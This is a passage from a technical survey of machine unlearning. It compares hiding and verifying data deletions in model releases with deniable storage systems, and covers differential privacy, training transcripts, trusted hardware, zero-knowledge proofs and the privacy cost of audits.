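As people request more deletions, unlearning reduces accuracy more, so the developer unlearns less thoroughly and ε rises. Violations become easier to detect, and, surprisingly, beyond a certain point the auditor does best by testing less. Lin and colleagues note that this matches a recent fall in audits in China despite growing numbers of requests, though audits could have fallen for many other reasons. The result also depends on what the auditor wants, because fewer tests save money in their analysis but go together with worse unlearning for the people who made the requests.

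Lin and colleagues also prove that announcing the number of tests in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret. A developer that knows the number can adjust its unlearning in response, so the auditor can use the announcement to encourage compliance. Both this result and the calculation of the best number of tests assume that the tests are independent and detect violations as well as the formula allows. With correlated snapshots and weaker tests, the same number of inspections would put less pressure on the developer.

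## What the storage defences would require of a training pipeline

TrueCrypt fails a second inspection because bytes change in supposedly free space and the user cannot explain why. Later systems try to give every change on the disk an innocent explanation.

A crude way to do this is to rewrite the whole disk whenever the user saves something. The software reads every block, encrypts it again with fresh randomness and writes it back. Every block looks different in the second snapshot, so the inspector cannot tell which ones the user meant to change. Chen and colleagues give a version of this as a simple example of oblivious RAM (ORAM), the general name for methods that hide which data a user accesses. The method is secure but far too slow for practical use, since saving one sentence on a terabyte disk means rewriting the whole terabyte.

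### Hiding writes in random places

HIVE, which Blass and colleagues built in 2014, was the first deniable storage system to use ORAM. It assumes that reads leave no trace, so it needs only write-only ORAM, which has less overhead. HIVE has a public volume and a hidden one, and it accompanies every access to one with a dummy access to the other, so an inspector cannot tell which access was real.

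Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that this protects more than it has to. The user admits to having public data, so there is no need to hide when it changes, and visible changes to it help explain why the disk is changing. Their system, DataLair, therefore disguises only the hidden writes. Every public write triggers one operation in the hidden area. If hidden data are waiting, the software encrypts them and writes them to a random free position. If not, it writes random bytes to a random free position.

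They prove that a system is secure in their version of the deniability game if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Hidden writes look alike. The changes on the disk must not depend on which hidden data the user wrote, even if the user writes to the same hidden file twice.
- Public writes look the same with or without a hidden one.

TrueCrypt fails the second condition. The early scheme that moved hidden files to random positions fails the first, because each update starts from the positions the previous update set.

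The second condition holds only if there are enough public writes, so DataLair caps the number of hidden writes per public write at φ = 1. Suppose the user saves a photo that fills 100 blocks, which gives DataLair 100 operations in the hidden area. If the user has 60 hidden blocks to save, 60 operations store them and the other 40 are dummies. If the user has 130, 30 must wait in memory until the next public write, because writing them immediately would change more blocks than saving the photo would account for.

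A stricter cap on hidden operations speeds up public writes. When DataLair performed a hidden operation only once in several public writes, public writes became about six times faster, reaching 12 MB per second, but hidden data had to wait longer.

### Writing in a fixed order

Writing to random positions is slow, especially on a hard disk, where a mechanical arm has to move to each one. Chen, Chakraborti and Sion (2019) pointed out in *PD-DM* that random positions are also unnecessary, because a hidden write can go in a predictable place as long as that place depends only on public activity.

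Their system fills the disk in order, alternating blocks of public data with random-looking bytes, and starts again at the beginning when it reaches the end. The random-looking bytes may be encrypted hidden data or meaningless filler. An inspector who compares two snapshots sees that the system has written more, and can attribute the change to the new public data. The survey calls this kind of fixed layout a canonical form.

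A related system, ECD, does not need public writes as cover. It divides the hidden area into segments, then moves and re-encrypts their contents at a fixed rate, whatever the user is doing. It writes new hidden data during the next move. The changes would have happened anyway, so they are not evidence that the user hid anything, but the fixed rate limits how much the user can hide.

### Relying on the device

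Other systems use physical properties of flash memory, which stores data as electric charge in cells. A controller can read one bit from a cell, or more than one if it measures the voltage more finely. *INFUSE* (Chen, Chakraborti and Sion, 2020) stores public data as single bits and encodes hidden data in the finer voltage differences. Imprecise manufacturing already makes voltages vary from cell to cell, so the user can attribute these differences to noise. PEARL uses a code that can represent the same public data in several ways, and the hidden data determines which one is written.

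This approach is fast, but its security depends on how well the designers understand the device. INFUSE assumes, mostly on empirical grounds, that inspectors cannot distinguish the two uses of a cell. DEFY, an earlier system for flash memory, disguised hidden data as public data that the user had securely deleted. Its designers argued that the two looked the same but did not prove it, and other researchers later showed that an inspector could expose the hidden data by repeatedly filling the device.

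### How much slower the disk becomes

The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues compares the speed of these systems with that of storage without deniability:

| System | Cover for hidden writes | Public data, share of normal speed | Hidden data, share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-B, a variant of HIVE | Write-only ORAM for all data | 0.4% overall | |
| DataLair | Write-only ORAM for hidden data | 19% | 1% |
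| PD-DM | Fixed order | 10% | 7% |
| INFUSE | Cell voltages | 94% | 3% |
| PEARL | Choice of code | 60% | 15% |

These figures come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable. For DataLair and PD-DM, "normal" means dm-crypt, the standard disk encryption on Linux. For INFUSE, it means an ordinary flash file system on simulated chips.

The 19% for DataLair is an average of very different read and write speeds. In tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, DataLair read public data at 84.1 MB per second, or 37% of dm-crypt's speed, but wrote it at 2.0 MB per second, or 1%. The figures for PD-DM match the same kind of average, but they come from a hard disk, whereas DataLair's come from a solid-state drive. On the same model of solid-state drive, PD-DM's own results work out at about 23% for public data and 22% for hidden data, so it was faster than DataLair on equal hardware, which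 the table does not show.

Writing is the operation these systems have to disguise, so most of the overhead is in writes. On a solid-state drive, public writes were about 105 times slower than normal with DataLair and 78 times slower with PD-DM, and HIVE was slower still. On a hard disk, HIVE took about a week to finish a standard benchmark that PD-DM finished in under four hours.

The systems also use up space. HIVE and DataLair must keep half of the disk free. PD-DM provides a public and a hidden volume, each about a fifth of the disk.

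### Translating the conditions

In an unlearning pipeline, the closest thing to a public write is a routine release, meaning a new version of the model that the developer would have published anyway. The closest thing to a hidden write is a deletion that the developer carries out in that release. If the aim is to protect the person who asked for deletion from someone who keeps every release, the storage conditions become three requirements:

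| Deniable storage | Unlearning |
|---|---|
| Public writes look the same with or without a hidden one | A release that contains a deletion looks like one that does not |
| Hidden writes look alike | A release does not show which record the developer deleted |
| The number of hidden writes per public write has a cap | The number of deletions per release has a cap |

Ordinary training does not meet the first requirement, because Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints and could usually tell a deletion from continued training on the same data.

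### A release with a deletion should look like one without

*Continual Differential Privacy versus Retroactivity* (Cohen, Dick and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition, differential privacy under continual observation, that comes very close to this requirement. The paper treats a dataset's history as a list of operations, each of which adds a record, deletes one or does nothing. The developer publishes an answer after every operation. The definition requires that replacing any one operation with "do nothing" hardly change the probability of any series of published answers, within limits set by ε and δ.

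If the replaced operation is Alice's deletion, she leaves in one history and stays for good in the other. The definition requires that an observer who collects every release find it hard to tell the two histories apart. It also protects people who never leave, because the replaced operation can be the one that added their record.

Developers meet such definitions by adding noise, and the four-number model shows how much the kind of noise matters. Suppose the developer again adds a random number with an average size of 2, and then the owner of the 8 leaves.

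If the developer reuses the same random number, say 1.3, the published values are 6.3 and 5.3. An observer who subtracts one from the other cancels the noise and learns that the average fell by exactly 1, so the person who left had a number 3 above the old average.

If the developer draws a new random number each time, say 1.3 and then −0.9, the published values are 6.3 and 3.1. Without the deletion, the second value would have been 4.1. The observer cannot tell how much of the drop comes from noise. A single later release satisfies ε = 0.5.

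Fresh noise gives less protection as releases accumulate, though. Someone who collects ten later releases can average them, which weakens the guarantee to ε = 5. To restore ε = 0.5 with this method, the developer would have to increase the average size of the noise to 20, which would make an answer of 4 useless.

For simple totals, the developer can add noise to partial sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive operations, and combine those sums to get each new total. Over 1,024 releases, each operation then affects at most 11 noisy sums instead of up to 1,024 noisy totals, so the developer can add much less noise.

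### Noise that serves a different purpose

Most certified unlearning methods also add noise, but they do so to make the unlearned model resemble a retrained one. That noise may do little to hide the deletion.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a certificate that covers the whole series of published models instead of each one separately. It notes that adding enough noise can make essentially any unlearning method certifiable, but the model may then perform badly.

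Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, also certify the whole series of releases. They update a model with a quick approximation to retraining and add noise to cover the approximation's error. If they drew independent noise for each release, its variance would have to exceed that for a single release by a factor roughly proportional to M, the maximum number of records the developer may delete before retraining. With M = 100, the noise's standard deviation would be about ten times as large. Instead, they keep the earlier noise and add a little more at each release, which needs about as much variance as a single release.

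But their reference is a series of retrained models, and such a series reveals deletions. For an average, their approximation is exact, so it needs no noise. The developer would publish 5 and then 4 with a perfect certificate for the whole series, and anyone could still work out the deleted 8.

Benarroch and colleagues also preserve accuracy by reusing noise. In their tests with handwritten digits and five correction steps per request, average accuracy was 81.0% when the method took account of noise already in the model and 62.1% when it did not. But someone who has the previous model already knows its noise, so only the new noise could hide a deletion from them. This fits the researchers' condition that the developer withdraw each old model.

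Whether noise builds up over many deletions depends on the setting. Benarroch and colleagues prove that it levels off for models whose training error has a single lowest point, because the correction steps gradually reduce old noise. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) considers models that learn new tasks between deletions. Under its stronger protection, which also removes deleted data from the developer's internal records, noise from each round carries over into the next, so the total grows.

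### Leaving the model unchanged

The simplest way to make a deletion invisible is to leave the model unchanged. The control-based definition by Cohen and colleagues allows this if the developer trains with differential privacy and then deletes the dataset.

This approach costs accuracy from the first day, whether or not anyone ever asks for deletion. Benarroch and colleagues measured the cost in their tests with handwritten digits, at ε = 0.5:

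| Method | Average accuracy | Computation per request, compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 88.3% after the last request | 100% |
| Certified unlearning, 51 correction steps | 87.4% | 25.5% |
| Certified unlearning, 5 correction steps | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| Differential privacy, all images | 76.6% | None |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per writer | 79.6% | None |

The last two rows are the only ones in which a deletion leaves no trace in the model. They lose about 12 and 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with full retraining. Limiting each writer to 34 images discarded 70% of the data but improved accuracy, because training needed less noise to hide any one writer.

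These figures apply to a model that the developer never updates. A developer who wants to publish new versions needs the protection to cover all of them.

### Retraining on a schedule

ECD hides changes by making them on a fixed schedule. The nearest equivalent is for a developer to retrain every month whether or not anyone has asked for deletion, so that a new model is not evidence of a request. CNIL already accepts periodic retraining, though to limit cost rather than to hide anything. Monthly retraining takes twelve full training runs a year, which the developer may already be doing if it updates its model often.

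A schedule hides when a request arrived but not what it contained. After ECD re-encrypts a segment, an inspector learns nothing from the new bytes. But a retrained model must make useful predictions, and these differ from the old model's in ways that depend on the missing record. Adding new records in the same update did not stop Chen, Zhang and colleagues' attack.

### What it costs to hide a deletion and carry it out

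A developer normally has to hide Alice's deletion, and later models should also behave as if she had never taken part. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) combines these two requirements and calls the second retroactivity. For totals and similar statistics, some private methods meet both without making errors grow any faster.

Cohen, Dick and colleagues proved in November 2026 that this is not always possible. Their example is a counting task in which a developer can add and delete records over T steps. The error can stay within a constant multiple of (log T)⁵ if only privacy is required, but it must eventually grow at least in proportion to T^(1/18) if both demands apply.

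The conflict comes from the algorithm's memory of earlier questions. A private algorithm can answer many questions accurately if it keeps track of what it has already answered. In this task the questions are themselves records, so when someone deletes a question, the algorithm's later answers must be almost independent of that question, and the algorithm loses much of the benefit of its memory.

The result settles the matter in principle, but we can infer little from it about practical overhead. For T = one million steps, T^(1/18) is only about 2.2. Ignoring the unknown constants, it does not overtake (log T)⁵ until T reaches about 10²⁴⁸, with natural logarithms. The task is also artificial, and nobody has shown a comparable gap for training a neural network.

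### Which record was deleted should not show

The definition by Cohen, Dick and colleagues also helps with the second requirement. A history in which Alice leaves can be turned into one in which Bob leaves by replacing her deletion with "do nothing", and then replacing that with Bob's deletion. Each step changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the two together change them by a factor of at most e^(2ε). With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, an observer who initially thinks Alice and Bob are equally likely to have left can become at most 73% confident about which of them it was.

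Deleting several records at once gives some protection even without added noise. In the four-number model, an observer can work out both the 8 and the 6 if the developer deletes them in separate releases, but only their total, 14, if it deletes them together.

How much this helps depends on what the observer already knows. If the numbers can be any whole numbers from 1 to 10, four pairs add up to 14: 4 and 10, 5 and 9, 6 and 8, or two 7s. If they must be four different even numbers from 2 to 8, only 6 and 8 fit. If the owner of the 8 has told everyone about leaving, the observer can subtract 8 from 14 to get 6. A larger batch leaves more possibilities, but in the ridge models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, an attacker still did much better than chance with 250 deletions at once.

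History-independent learning, a seemingly more direct solution in which the same data always lead to the same weights, can still show whose data are missing because the weights depend on the training data. PD-DM's canonical form is similar, but its layout depends only on public data and so cannot reveal anything about hidden data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built models of this kind that extract features with fixed, hand-designed filters and fit the remaining weights with exact formulas. In 2,400 deletion requests, a quick deletion always gave the same model as retraining, apart from rounding errors. For a single layer of weights, it was more than 50 times faster. But the fully hand-designed model classified only 49% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. Using features from a large public network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee of exact deletion then no longer covered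 the data used to train that network.

Since a comparison of the old and new models still exposes such deletions, the researchers conclude that hiding a request requires added noise.

### Limiting the deletions in each release

DataLair must cap hidden writes because public writes can explain only a limited number of them. Likewise, a model release with one deletion among a million new records is easier to pass off as routine than one with 100,000 deletions.

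Published unlearning methods do have caps, but for other reasons. Kuang and Xia cap the total number of deleted records at M because their approximation gets worse as deletions accumulate. When a request would exceed the cap, the developer retrains. In their differential privacy tests, Benarroch and colleagues capped the number of records per person at 134 or 34, and a higher cap reduced accuracy. Their certified method is not designed to hide how many people left.

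A cap on deletions per release helps hide that anyone left, but the smaller batches make it easier to tell which person left. Storage designers do not face this trade-off, because encryption hides the contents of each write however few writes there are.

Excess deletions also cannot wait as hidden writes can, because the legal limit is one month, or three with an extension. Suppose a developer publishes a release every month, deletes at most 10 people's records each time and receives 30 requests a month. The sixtieth request, which arrives at the end of the second month, would have to wait for the sixth release, about four months later. A busy developer would have to raise the cap, publish more often or filter the model's outputs until the records are deleted.

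### Where the analogy fails

Hidden data on a disk can look like random bytes to everyone else because only the owner, who has a secret key, needs to read them. A model's weights have to work for all its users without a key, so those users can inspect any influence that a record has on its predictions.

Storage designers can make the inspector's advantage negligible. Their defences make storage slower and take up more space, but the stored data stays fully accurate. Differential privacy leaves the observer with a small but real advantage, and reducing it further usually makes the model less accurate.

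Much of the design of storage defences also goes into hiding where a change took place. Ordinary retraining changes nearly every weight, so the position of a change reveals little, but the pattern of changes can still reveal what the developer removed. Retraining only one shard is faster, but someone with the weights can then see which sub-model changed, and so which part of the data contained the deleted record.

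Device-based defences rely on natural variation as cover. Random differences between training runs do not provide enough cover for models on their own, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues detected deletions even after full retraining.

Finally, someone who uses deniable storage encrypts the hidden data before any inspector takes a first snapshot of the disk. A model developer, however, may have published a model trained on Alice's data before she asked for deletion, and nobody can recall the copies. Noise in later releases can help to hide whether her data was removed, but it does not affect what the first release reveals.

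### Protection that removes the evidence

If a deletion leaves no visible trace, an auditor cannot detect it by comparing weights. Knowing every other record and who asked for deletion does not help, because differential privacy limits what an observer can conclude even with that knowledge.

If the series of releases satisfies ε = 0.5 with a negligible δ, an auditor's test with a 5% false positive rate can detect at most 8.2% of real single-record deletions. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues' test accepted 96.1% of complete deletions of individual images and 0.4% of models retrained without any deletion. Those rates are possible only if ε for the whole request is at least 5.5.

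Their requests covered many images, though, and differential privacy protects a group less than it protects one record. If each record has ε = 0.5, a group of eleven has ε = 5.5. The guarantee therefore does not rule out strong evidence that the developer deleted a large batch, but it does not imply that such evidence exists.

Even then, the auditor could not confirm that the batch included Alice. If a test accepts 96.1% of complete batches, then under the same guarantee it must also accept at least 93.6% of batches missing only her record. To give a person both privacy and proof, the auditor would need other evidence, such as a record of how the developer trained the model.

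## Evidence from the training process, and what an audit discloses

Inspecting weights, however often, can't show whether the developer uses those same weights to answer users. It also can't show whether the developer has kept the deleted data, or an old model trained on them, somewhere else. In the four-number model, a developer could show the auditor a weight of 4 and go on serving 5. It could also serve 4 but keep the 8 in a file for next year's model.

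These gaps can arise without dishonesty. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a way to serve a language model after unlearning in which the original model still drafts every answer. The software compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to each draft. If the original model's is much higher, the draft probably contains deleted material, so the software rejects it and has the original model try again without the words in the rejected draft. This helps keep the answers fluent, but the original weights stay in use as long as the product does. An auditor who inspected the unlearned weights would be examining a model used to filter the answers, not the one that writes them.

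Tiwary and colleagues also want developers to give users evidence of deletion. They use the same gap in likelihood, which should be large for the forget set and close to zero for the retain set. If an unlearning method leaves too small a gap, they train the model further. Their target is for the original model to give each token (a word or part of one) in the deleted text about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model gives it, on average. The developer therefore calculates the evidence itself, from two models that only it has, after training one of them to produce a good result. This may help an honest developer check its work, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts the developer.

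### Linking answers to weights

Anyone with two files of weights can check whether they are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. A developer can publish a hash to commit to a file without revealing it. But someone who uses a model through a website sees only its answers and needs a way to link those answers to the committed weights.

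A zero-knowledge proof can provide this link by convincing a verifier that the committed weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list systems that differ widely in speed. One takes more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens. A newer commercial system proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, on one graphics processor. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, but its software needed a lot of computation and did not yet use graphics processors.

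Xia and colleagues also mention less demanding approaches. A verifier can compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which gives only statistical evidence, or have several providers run the same computation, which works if at least one is honest.

In *TrustErase*, Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026) address a related problem with published models, in which a developer releases an adapter and claims it makes the model forget certain classes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a fixed base model behaves. An authority that holds secret matrices from the adapter's training can work out which classes the adapter should make the model forget. The researchers tested this only on small image classifiers.

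All these methods can show which weights a developer uses, but not which data produced them.

### The training record as a trace

In storage research, a trace-oriented adversary sees the ordered list of reads and writes as well as snapshots of the disk. An auditor with records of the training process has a similar advantage. The weight is 5 whether or not the developer deleted the 2 and the 8, so the auditor cannot confirm the deletion from snapshots, but could confirm it from a reliable record that the developer averaged only the 4 and the 6. This fits Thudi and colleagues' argument that an auditor has to check the algorithm rather than the weights.

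The comparison is weaker for record-keeping, because a solid-state drive's controller logs writes whether or not the user wants it to, while a developer writes its own training records and may be lying. The auditor therefore needs a way to check those records. Published methods rerun parts of the training or use special hardware or cryptographic proofs.

### Transcripts with checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the developer for a transcript containing the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed computed from the dataset. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits finished weights.

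A model fits examples unusually well just after training on them. For each checkpoint, the verifier then takes 1% of the examples that supposedly came just before it and checks that the model's error on them has fallen more than its error on examples held out of training. It also looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. If part of the transcript looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat that part of the training and compare the results.

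The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any repeated training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on models with up to a billion weights. On GPT-2, the checks were good at detecting when a developer had left out even small amounts of data that it claimed to have used.

A developer that fakes a deletion tells the opposite lie, claiming to have left out data that it used. The memorisation check cannot find data that the verifier does not know about. In the experiments, large additions changed the weights more than expected, which exposed a stretch of training with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so even 5% is about 25 million, while Alice's record might have a few hundred. The researchers acknowledge that small additions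 can escape their tests. An auditor checking a deletion would at least know which record should be missing, but the researchers did not test that case.

They call their methods heuristic because they have no proof that every false transcript would fail. The verifier also has to see the training data, the weights and the code, and the developer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret. A transcript of the original training run contains Alice's record, so keeping it for an auditor conflicts with deleting her data. A transcript of a full retraining run avoids this problem because it needs only the retain set.

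### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program and produces a signed statement of what it ran. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could use one. The developer commits to the data and the model by publishing hashes. The environment carries out the training and the deletion, and users check the signature.

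The signature is evidence that the agreed program ran on the committed data, as long as the hardware works as promised. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody can interfere with the protected area or infer its secrets, for example from timing. Limited memory and the need for graphics processors make large models harder to handle. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not build or time this version, but they cite a system by Weng and colleagues that uses trusted hardware to verify unlearning done by retraining shards.

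### Proving a deletion

Eisenhofer and colleagues' main scheme replaces the hardware with cryptography. The developer keeps a list of the records in the training data and a list of deleted records, and works in rounds:

1. Users ask the developer to add or delete records.
2. The developer updates the model with an algorithm that everyone agreed on in advance, then publishes hashes of the new model and both lists.
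3. It also publishes a proof that the new model follows from the previous round, that no record is on both lists, and that every record already on the deletion list is still there.
4. It gives each person who asked for deletion a short proof that their record is on the deletion list, and therefore not in the training data.

Users or an auditor must keep checking later rounds, or the developer could put a deleted record back. In the four-number model, a developer who secretly kept using the 2 and the 8 could not produce a valid proof for its next weight.

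The researchers timed the scheme on a linear model trained on 100 records with ten features each. Proving the training took about four and a half minutes. The table shows the times for then deleting ten records:

| Unlearning method | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the updates that the records directly caused | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
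| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

Gradient ascent is the quickest unlearning method to prove, but Hu and colleagues recovered deleted postcodes from models treated with methods of this kind. A valid proof shows that the developer ran the agreed method on the agreed records, but not that the method works. Retraining avoids this problem, though its proof took more than five times as long.

The largest model they tried was a neural network with one hidden layer of four neurons and about 50 weights in total. Generating the proof of its training took 24 minutes, and checking the proof took almost seven. The scheme doesn't require trust in the developer or a chip manufacturer, but it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on enough honest people checking each round. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) cites research showing that dishonest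 developers can forge the evidence in some published schemes.

### Proofs for larger models

Since then, researchers have applied proofs to models with billions of weights, mostly by proving less. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical because it would take too much computation. They cite Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, and training takes many thousands of steps.

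Proving fine-tuning takes less computation if the developer trains only an adapter and leaves the base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly two to four days for 10,000 steps. A verifier could check the proofs for all 10,000 steps together in about 0.13 seconds. For VeriLoRA, another such system, Xia and colleagues list proving times of up to 249 seconds per step on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 29 days. In their own tests of VeriLoRA, checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it, so an auditor would also need a lot of computing power.

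These systems could prove that an adapter's training left out Alice's record, but the proof covers only the adapter. If the developer used her record to train the base model, retraining the adapter doesn't remove the record's influence.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, prove that an unlearning step was carried out, rather than a training run. In their setting, a company distributes a model to phones, and each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. When the company wants the models to forget something, it sends the phones a list of weights to set to zero. Each phone makes the change, adjusts other weights to keep the model useful to its owner, and proves that it followed the instructions, without showing its weights to the company. For a Vision Transformer, an image model, the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory to produce, and was about 400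 MB. The Vision Transformer recovered about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data, but a small language model recovered only about 70% of its original accuracy. As with gradient ascent, the proof shows that the phone made the edit, not that the edit removed the data's influence.

Liang and colleagues leave out training. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses some text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit that text. The developer then proves how large the committed model's error on the text is. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the proof that Liang and colleagues timed take a total of 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and checking takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half an hour but is needed only once per model.

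This is a big advance in scale, but it proves only the result of an output test. Although an auditor can be sure which weights produced the result, a good result can't show that any information was removed from the hidden layers.

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training on 100 records | About 50 weights | 24 minutes |
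| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on an adapter | 13 billion weights, nearly all fixed | 4 minutes |
| ZK-APEX | One unlearning edit | A Vision Transformer | 2 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's error on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 2 minutes |

In ZkAudit, an earlier system, the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Auditors can then request further calculations on the committed dataset and weights. Liang and colleagues report that proving one training step took 328 seconds for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights.

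### The compliance game and the curiosity game

An audit can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Tang and colleagues study an auditor who follows the rules but wants to learn who else is in the training data. The auditor knows the forget set but can only query the model, without seeing its weights or gradients.

They describe the developer's honesty with a number η between 0 and 1, which is the share of the unlearning update the developer carries out. In the four-number model, deleting the 8 should move the weight from 5 to 4. With η = 1 the weight reaches 4, with η = 0.5 it stops at 4.5, and with η = 0 it stays at 5.

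In the compliance game, the developer carries out either the full update or only part of it, and the auditor has to use the model's answers to decide which. The auditor may wrongly accept a partial update, with probability α, or wrongly reject a full one, with probability α′.

In the curiosity game, the auditor uses the same answers to guess whether a particular person's record is in the retain set. The auditor's advantage, β, is 0 if the answers do not help it guess and 1 if they let it determine with certainty whether the record is there.

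Both games depend on detecting a small shift in the weights. Suppose the auditor can tell a weight of 4 from a weight of 4.5, and so can catch a developer who did half the work. If the owner of the 6 had never taken part, the correct weight after the deletion would be the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. This auditor can also tell 4 from 3, so if it knows the other numbers, it can find out whether the 6 is in the data.

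This model has only one weight, so every record pushes it in either the same direction or the opposite one. With more weights, two records can push in unrelated directions, and a question that detects one may not detect the other. Tang and colleagues use ρ to measure the overlap between the effects of the person's record and the forget set. It is 1 or −1 if both push the weights along the same line, and 0 if their effects are unrelated.

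### The theorem for convex models

For convex models, Tang and colleagues prove that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − error terms,

where

κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) × (influence of the person's record) / (combined influence of the forget set).

The error terms shrink towards zero as the training set grows, provided the number of queries and the amount of noise in the answers stay fixed. Therefore, if κ is above zero, an audit on a large dataset cannot make both kinds of error very rare while revealing almost nothing about that person.

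In the experiments with requests covering up to a tenth of the data, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed people. If the auditor makes each kind of error 5% of the time, β is then at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, ignoring the error terms. An auditor who starts with even odds that one of these people is in the data could then guess correctly 59% of the time.

Small violations are harder to catch, and catching them reveals more. In one example with η = 0.9, κ was 2.96, so the formula uses its maximum of 1. An auditor with the same error rates would have a β of at least 0.9 and could guess correctly 95% of the time.

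These figures concern the people most at risk. Most records in the experiments had almost no overlap with the forget set, and for them the theorem guarantees little or no leak. The risk is greater for someone whose record affects the model in a similar way to the deleted ones. If a patient with a rare disease has their record removed from a hospital's model, the audit might reveal more about other patients with that disease than about everyone else. Larger deletion requests reduce the risk to any one person, since κ fell roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of deleted records.

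Two obvious remedies don't work well. Adding noise to the answers protects the retained data but makes the audit less reliable, and the auditor can compensate by asking more questions. The auditor could instead avoid questions that reveal anything about retained people, but it would have to know who those people are to do so.

The theorem assumes a specific unlearning method and an auditor who chooses questions without targeting any particular person whose data was retained. It also measures what the auditor learns from the answers, not how much the audit adds to existing risks. If thousands of customers can already query the model, an auditor who asks similar questions may create little new exposure. But if only a hospital's doctors can use the model, the audit could let an outsider query it for the first time.

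### Experiments on neural networks

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because they are not convex. To see whether the conflict persists, Tang and colleagues trained 128 fully connected networks on shopping records and 32 ResNet-18 networks on small photographs. They used gradient ascent to delete 1,000 shopping records or 500 photographs, and also tested SalUn on the shopping records. To imitate a dishonest developer, they stopped the unlearning early.

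As the auditor asked more questions, it made fewer errors about compliance but learned more about a retained record. Ten randomly chosen questions were enough for it to easily detect a developer that had done only a tenth of the work. At the same level of audit error, the auditor learned more about the retained record with SalUn than with gradient ascent. It also did better when all the deleted photographs came from one class, which fits the theory, because records of the same class tend to push the weights in similar directions.

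Each experiment followed one retained record, so the results show that the conflict can occur in neural networks but not how many people it affects. A privacy-preserving audit might still be possible for some networks, since no theorem rules it out.

### When the auditor has the weights

The theorem does not cover an auditor who has the weights. In principle, such an auditor could run a test that responds only to traces of the forget set, but they could also run any other query on the model, any number of times and without added noise. They can therefore learn at least as much about the retained data as an auditor who can only send queries. Tang and colleagues warn that access to weights or gradients can even let an auditor reconstruct training examples.

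The weights also let the auditor test the hidden layers for traces of the forget set, but this does not help if the developer serves a different model.

Repeated inspection probably increases the privacy risk. Xue and colleagues' attack identified retained photographs more accurately when it used both the old and the new model than when it used either alone. An auditor who collects weights at every deletion can make the same comparison each time.

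### Proofs that reveal little beyond compliance

A zero-knowledge proof of unlearning could avoid this conflict, because the auditor can confirm, without seeing the model or its answers, that the developer followed the agreed procedure. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme, users see only hashes and proofs. This hides the records if there are too many possibilities to try them all. If a record contained only a blood type, someone could identify it by hashing all eight types and comparing the results. Users also learn whether each round added or deleted data, so they know when deletions happen. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to future work.

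How much a proof reveals depends on what it proves. Liang and colleagues' proof hides the model's weights but reveals its error on the chosen text. If the text is Alice's, the auditor could have calculated the same error from the model's answers, and an unusually small error would suggest that her text was in the training data. A proof that her record is on the deletion list does not involve the model's answers.

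A proof that a deletion was done may reveal nothing else, but it doesn't limit what can be learned from the models. If the developer publishes its weights before and after the deletion, an outsider can compare them, however the auditor checked it.

The proof also covers only a specific record, not the information in it, so the model may still encode Alice's postcode from a relative's record.

Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that users would need a separate proof that the developer is using the latest model to answer their queries. They also describe secure erasure as a difficult problem in its own right. The developer can prove that the committed dataset no longer contains a user's record, but not that it has wiped a copy of the record from a back-up drive.
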